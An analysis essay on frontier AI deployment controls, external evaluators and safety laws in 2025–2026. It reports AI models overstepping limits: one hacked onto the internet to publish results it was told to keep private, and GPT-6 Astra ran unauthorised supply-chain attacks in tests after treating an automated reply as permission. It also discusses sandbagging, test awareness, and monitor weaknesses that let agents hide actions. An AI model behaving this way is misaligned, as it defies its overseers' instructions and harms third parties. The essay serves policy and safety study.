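Starting with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has required alignment tests, which it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, before wide internal use of a model. It combined these tests with stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought.

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet comply with the new controls. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, while many other projects stayed paused. This order makes sense because stopping all internal use would also stop the research that could make the model safer.

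The monitoring closed a gap that the Hugging Face breach had exposed. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest uses, but the breach came from an evaluation.

OpenAI had already withdrawn another model from internal use. The unreleased model, built to work on a task for long periods, had attracted attention in May for its mathematical results. According to Transformer, OpenAI told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI recorded other misbehaviour, took the model down and later restored it to internal use with better safeguards. No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model or add safeguards, and an employee who posts as Roon said the withdrawal had slowed the company's research.

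So OpenAI was willing to give up a useful internal model, at least for a while. But it disclosed the incident only on 20 July, at least ten weeks after it happened. About two months earlier, in May, it had publicised the model's mathematics without mentioning this behaviour.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research intended to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a similar rule in law. The legal wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

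The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by using a model to write code that filters training data. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the result. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

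Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work. It restricts only one kind of research, so the company can still use the model internally during the 14 days. The proposal by annawang, introduced in the first section, is stricter about internal use, and Patel would add a period of public use.

| Proposal | Length | What has to wait | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Research on making future models more capable | Alignment, security and other safety work |
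| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Use in making future frontier models more capable | |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use | Safety testing; emergencies that an auditor approves |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days of public use | Use in building a successor | |

Exempting safety work is sensible, but it is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. A method that stops a model from cheating on long programming tasks makes it safer and probably also makes it a better programmer. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and that the public can't check whether the company observes the 14 days. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, could check both, and Anthropic has begun working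 with some.

The rule also needs to define which models it covers. annawang's version compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so developers can't avoid the wait through a series of small steps.

### How much time a wait gains

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that far exceeds human ability. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by about 37. The delay is limited because research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

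A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the company does research at speed s₁ with its previous model and would do it at speed s₂ with the new one. In a wait of W days, it gets through work that would have taken W × s₁/s₂ days with the new model. The time lost for each new model is therefore

W × (1 − s₁/s₂)

If a new model makes research 25% faster, waiting 60 days to use it internally delays research by 12 days, and waiting 14 days delays it by about three. If the model makes research twice as fast, the delays are 30 days and seven. These delays add up over successive models, so the total can be longer than a single wait. If new models hardly speed up research, waiting delays it very little, but there is also little acceleration to slow down.

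The AI Futures Project made its own estimates, which Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
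| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures depend on the developer keeping to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer. The basic assumption, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research,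 is plausible given METR's finding, but nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining cycle. Limited computing power or poor research judgement could slow such a cycle.

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. To gain a year or two, a law requiring such a wait would have to make it much longer or be combined with other measures.

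Besides adding time before superintelligence, a wait gives the developer time to find problems before the new model works on its successor. Fourteen days is 14 times as long as the review of Mythos Preview, and long enough for some of the multi-day tasks that the review couldn't include. But Anthropic gets this second benefit only if it uses the time to test the model.

### Why Anthropic started with 14 days

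The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. He assumes that rapid self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress halted during each wait, Anthropic would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of those 84 days, partly because research continues during the waits in their model.

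Häggström also criticises Amodei for recommending a longer wait without adopting one unilaterally. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He opposes stopping development because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

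The main disagreement is therefore about how dangerous Anthropic's work is. Someone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger will find 14 days absurd and won't be satisfied even with 90. But Amodei's position has a weakness even by his own standard, because he thinks the law could reasonably start at 60 to 90 days.

Competition explains part of the difference. Amodei has described Anthropic's lead at the time of Mythos as "several-month", according to Tech Trenches. If only Anthropic waited, 37 days spread over several years of development would use up a modest part of such a lead, while 126 days could use up most of it. A company that wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to adopt the short wait on its own but ask for a law before adopting the long one. Anthropic also has a reason to start small with a procedure it hasn't tried, but that reason becomes weaker once it has used the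 procedure on a few models.

### Whether long internal use leaves the public behind

There is also a case against keeping models inside the company for long, because only insiders then know what the best model can do and the public has to take their word for it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a general trend towards restricting frontier AI that leaves fewer people in control of the information and the power. Apollo Research's scenario of a company that gains power unnoticed reflects the same concern.

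Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. As companies get closer to automating AI research, they have more to gain from using their best model themselves and less from selling it. Preparing a public release also takes effort away from that research. He therefore wants to forbid a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

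It isn't clear that the delay between internal use and public release has been growing. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June, and The Straits Times reports that the company has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The capability gap between internal and public models is a better reason for concern. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, a model held back for three months is now as far ahead of public models as one held back for six months used to be.

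The 14-day waiting period doesn't cause this gap. During that time, a developer can prepare a model for release, or even release it, but its researchers can't use it to build the next one. A rule that delays only the public release widens the gap, because insiders can use the extra time to get further ahead.

Patel's strongest argument is that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor. This is convincing when the danger is that the model is misaligned or that monitors can't follow what it does, but less convincing when the danger is misuse. Many strangers can keep trying different prompts to get a public model to help with an attack, whereas a company can choose and watch the few people who use an internal one. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because attackers might use its hacking skills, which is a much smaller problem when only a limited group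 of employees has access.

A rule requiring public release would also help competitors keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They keep up partly by training on American models' answers. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, but rivals could still learn from the models' answers to other questions.

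Developers could close much of the gap in knowledge without releasing the model. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing a system card before internal deployment and sharing it with selected staff and government agencies. If developers also published a version, the public would learn what the model can do and how it has misbehaved, but would still depend on the company's account. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview despite withholding the model, but only six weeks after its staff started using the model.

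## Outside testers: how much time and access they get

Most of what the public knows about a new model's safety comes from the company that built it. Outside testers give a second account and sometimes find problems the developer missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives both as reasons for inviting them. Outside testers include non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, security firms such as Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nearly all depend on the developer for access to the model and for the testing dates, and often for permission to publish.

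### What a tester needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get limited access to the model, little information about it, and days rather than weeks to examine it.

In one to three weeks, a team can run the tests it already has and try simple attacks. It usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or repeat runs that went wrong. A short test therefore finds obvious weaknesses but can miss abilities that take work to draw out. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

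Testers also need a version close to the one customers will get, though an early checkpoint leaves the developer more time to fix the problems they find. OpenAI gave testers both versions of o3, a 2025 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

Refusals can hide an ability, so testers need a version of the model without safeguards. They also need its raw chain of thought, because a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed. Good results can be hard to interpret too. Apollo, for example, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect the model's awareness of being tested. Testers can judge this better if staff tell them what the model was trained on and what the developer's own tests found.

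For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication.

All of this is still black-box access, in which testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it, while one with log-probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood directly. White-box access lets testers examine the whole model, including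 its internal activity, and retrain it as they like.

Deeper access also exposes more information that a competitor could copy. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site.

Models without safeguards can also cause problems during testing. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside a test's intended boundaries. AISI published a report on an incident of its own, which occurred during an exercise that ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. Outside testers therefore need isolation and monitoring about as good as the developer's.

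### How long testers have had

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR considered its time with o3 short compared with its time with the earlier o1. OpenAI denied compromising safety.

Most of the figures in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen compiled them with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked them, so they are provisional, though they come with quotations from system cards and testers' reports. Charnock and colleagues are the source for the Claude Sonnet 4 row and also support the Claude Sonnet 4.5 row. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

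| Model | Released | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from the dates |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
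| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | 1 week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

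Since the start of 2025, only GPT-5 has come close to the European standard. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and delivered preliminary results after 16 business days.

The Financial Times' claim is consistent with how OpenAI tested its older models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and the red-teamers for GPT-4o had months to test it. But those experts tried a series of unfinished versions, whereas METR runs a defined set of tests on particular checkpoints. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to two or three weeks for the later ones. METR's complaint about o3 may refer to the full version of o1, released in December 2024, which isn't on the list.

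Anthropic gave its testers about a week in 2025, and AISI got only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received checkpoints of that model 12 and 10 days before its release. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

The table can't establish an industry trend, because developers don't disclose how long testers had access to most models, and the disclosed periods may not be typical. The length of access also doesn't measure how much work testers did. A tester may receive a model a week before launch but have to report after four days, and the figures don't include how many people worked on the testing.

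A day of testing also achieves less as the tasks get longer. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's newest simulated network took 42.6 hours. A team given three working days, from Monday morning to Wednesday evening, has about 57 hours. It could start many runs at once, but it wouldn't have time to correct its set-up after seeing the first results and run the test again.

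### Government testers

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the US Commerce Department. Both rely on agreements with developers. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to give the US institute early access to its next frontier model, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Scale AI, which helped the institute develop its tests, describes the testing as voluntary in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. OpenAI has since renegotiated its agreement with the Commerce Department, according to Blockchain News.

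Both institutes concentrate on severe harms. For o3, the American institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and AISI tested these and chemical capabilities. AISI also tests safeguards. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

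An institute that gets access through a voluntary agreement can't stop a release, but it can report its findings to the developer and its government, and publish them. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The prime minister had seen the results shortly before publication. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released product had stricter safeguards.

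Those results came from the network on which GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. AISI built it to resemble a well-defended company and expected it to challenge models for months. Both Astra models took control of the target in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the network had no human defenders, and one of its main protections was off. A misconfigured router also let the models skip an intended stage of the attack. AISI's account is more useful because it reports such mistakes.

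### AISI's tests of Astra's behaviour

AISI's most important finding about GPT-6 Astra came from a pre-release test of whether models would attack anything outside the defined scope of a security task. AISI gave the task to Astra and two older models in a simulation, so they couldn't reach live systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The smallest number of runs per model that would produce both Astra's and Sol's percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If AISI ran each model that many times, the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance,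 but Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's announcement that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra's greater skill may be part of the explanation, because a model has to be very capable to complete such an attack, and failed attempts don't count. But AISI also found that Astra carried out other unauthorised attack activities more often than the older models, so it was probably also more likely to attempt such an attack. OpenAI's result may be correct on average across its own tests and still not apply to a long security task like AISI's.

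The instructions account for some of the behaviour. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

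The 29.2% doesn't predict what customers will see, because OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI concludes that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. That is enough to show that a developer shouldn't rely on Astra's training alone when turning off the classifiers.

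OpenAI knew about these results before the launch. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that Astra's system card described them but the launch announcement left them out. AISI published its own account more than three weeks later.

### From short visits to embedded evaluators

According to its own list of publications, METR argued in January 2025 that tests before release can't cover what happens during training and internal use. In 2026, developers began to let outsiders examine more than a finished model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

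Some of the work took place inside the companies. METR (2026) reports that two of its people and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also ran a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which one researcher from each non-profit tested its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

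During the pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites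 an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is reasonable because a critical report could cost Accenture far more than its evaluation fee.

METR joined Anthropic on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest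 level.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how well evaluations work, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. The table shows the terms of all four agreements, as thezvi and ITPro quote them, alongside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
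| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | | No prior approval; Anthropic can ask for removals in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
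| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests run after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

At Anthropic, the removals cover customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. Apollo has a similar right to explain how removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

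OpenAI's rule about conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm, and no record of the alarm exists. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

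### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

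The scope is narrow too. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to examine internal incidents, but its first assessment covers one training run. A second, on monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope. thezvi objects mainly that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the programme a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". According to thezvi, OpenAI said the dismissals involved inappropriate sharing of information with outside safety researchers. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

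OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It describes the assessments as partly a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among developers.

The critics are right about the pledge. The lack of an industry standard doesn't help OpenAI much, because Altman set the standard himself when he compared assessors to employees, who don't need permission to talk to their colleagues. But the programme goes well beyond ordinary testing before release, because it lets assessors examine checkpoints, training data and monitoring records from the training run as well as the finished model.

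Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what both companies promised, though it has been running only since October. A separate METR review of Anthropic, published in November, shows that redaction could still be a problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted, "We redacted a lot". He argued that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress would help others to speed up too. He may be right, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's main conclusion.

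METR has shown that it will publish an unfavourable verdict. It wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The size of the team is a bigger concern. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They will have to choose what to examine, so a problem may be missing from their reports because they never looked for it.

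Embedded evaluators also work too slowly to replace tests before each release. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run until about March 2027, and at one flagship every 51 days, OpenAI would release two more models in that time. The work planned with Transluce for early 2027 is more directly relevant to release decisions, because OpenAI intends to share information on how it uses evaluation results to make them.

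## Legal duties that fix what must be done before release

Most of the steps described so far began as company policy. Since August 2025, the European Union has required some of them by law. California followed in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws mainly require developers to assess severe risks and report on them by certain dates. None requires official approval before a release.

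### Which models the laws cover

The laws define frontier models by the number of operations (single calculations) used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

| Law | Models covered | Internal use | Power to stop a release |
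|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations | Counts if the model is meant for the market; purely internal models are mostly exempt | The European Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers send the state regular summaries of the risks | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | | None |

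The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's broad duties into steps and deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It mostly requires disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 that would have imposed safety and testing obligations. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

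Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, which will require annual audits from 2028. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three state laws as transparency legislation.

### Before training ends

A developer can usually work out before a training run starts whether the model will pass these thresholds. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the model passes 10²⁵ operations after about three days and 10²⁶ after 29. The EU therefore starts its first deadline when the developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has barely begun.

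Under the code, a developer needs a safety framework within four weeks of that notification. It also writes risk scenarios and runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance. OpenAI gives two examples of such points, neither tied to a set date during training: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year, but the developer largely decides what the framework commits it to. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". OpenAI also keeps two frameworks. Keeping two can be reasonable, since a company may want to try stricter rules without making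 every experiment legally binding. But it also lets a company break its better-known promises without necessarily breaking the framework it wrote for the law.

### Before internal use

Neither the EU nor California sets a deadline for developers to finish a safety review before their staff use a model. California's SB 53 does require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively within the company. It also requires them to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

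The summaries are infrequent compared with the pace of releases. A model used internally for six weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview was, could begin that use just after one summary and reach its first customers before the next.

For internal use, OpenAI's legal framework covers only risks that come from a model circumventing oversight, which is the internal risk that SB 53 specifically addresses. This part of the framework would not cover an employee misusing a model, or a model giving its developer an unfair lead in research.

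### On or before the release date

The EU code requires a developer to fully assess a model's systemic risks and decide that they are acceptable before releasing it. The developer must record both the assessment and the decision in a Safety and Security Model Report and submit it to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

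SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at release. A large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.

Both deadlines fall on the release date, so officials may first see the evidence when customers can already use the model. Developers have to start the work earlier. A developer that gives evaluators the 20 business days described as appropriate in the code has to hand over the model about four weeks before launch. But the laws give the authorities no comparable period before launch.

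### After release

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the model report for its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. If OpenAI released a flagship every 51 days, it would release three more before the first check, so by then the model would often no longer be among its most capable. Changes that undermine the original judgement matter more because they call for a new assessment whenever they happen.

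The laws also set deadlines for reporting accidents. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

California's SB 53 defines reportable accidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53.

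### Who can stop a release

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation but does not allow an order to withhold a model. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for developers with more revenue.

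The United States government can nevertheless cut off access to a model without an AI safety law. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which was widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos.

### Federal policy and the White House Accord

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

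The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including controls to stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
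- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord goes further than the state laws by covering training directly and having every signatory promise an outside assessment. But it is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

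*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI relies on older and more general law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that unsafe training and testing made the company a public nuisance.

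The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, and the state also wants any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

The request for a court order could matter much more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could then set details of pre-release work that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

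OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is right that OpenAI wasn't alone, but this doesn't answer the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on either claim.

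### How often regulation delays a release

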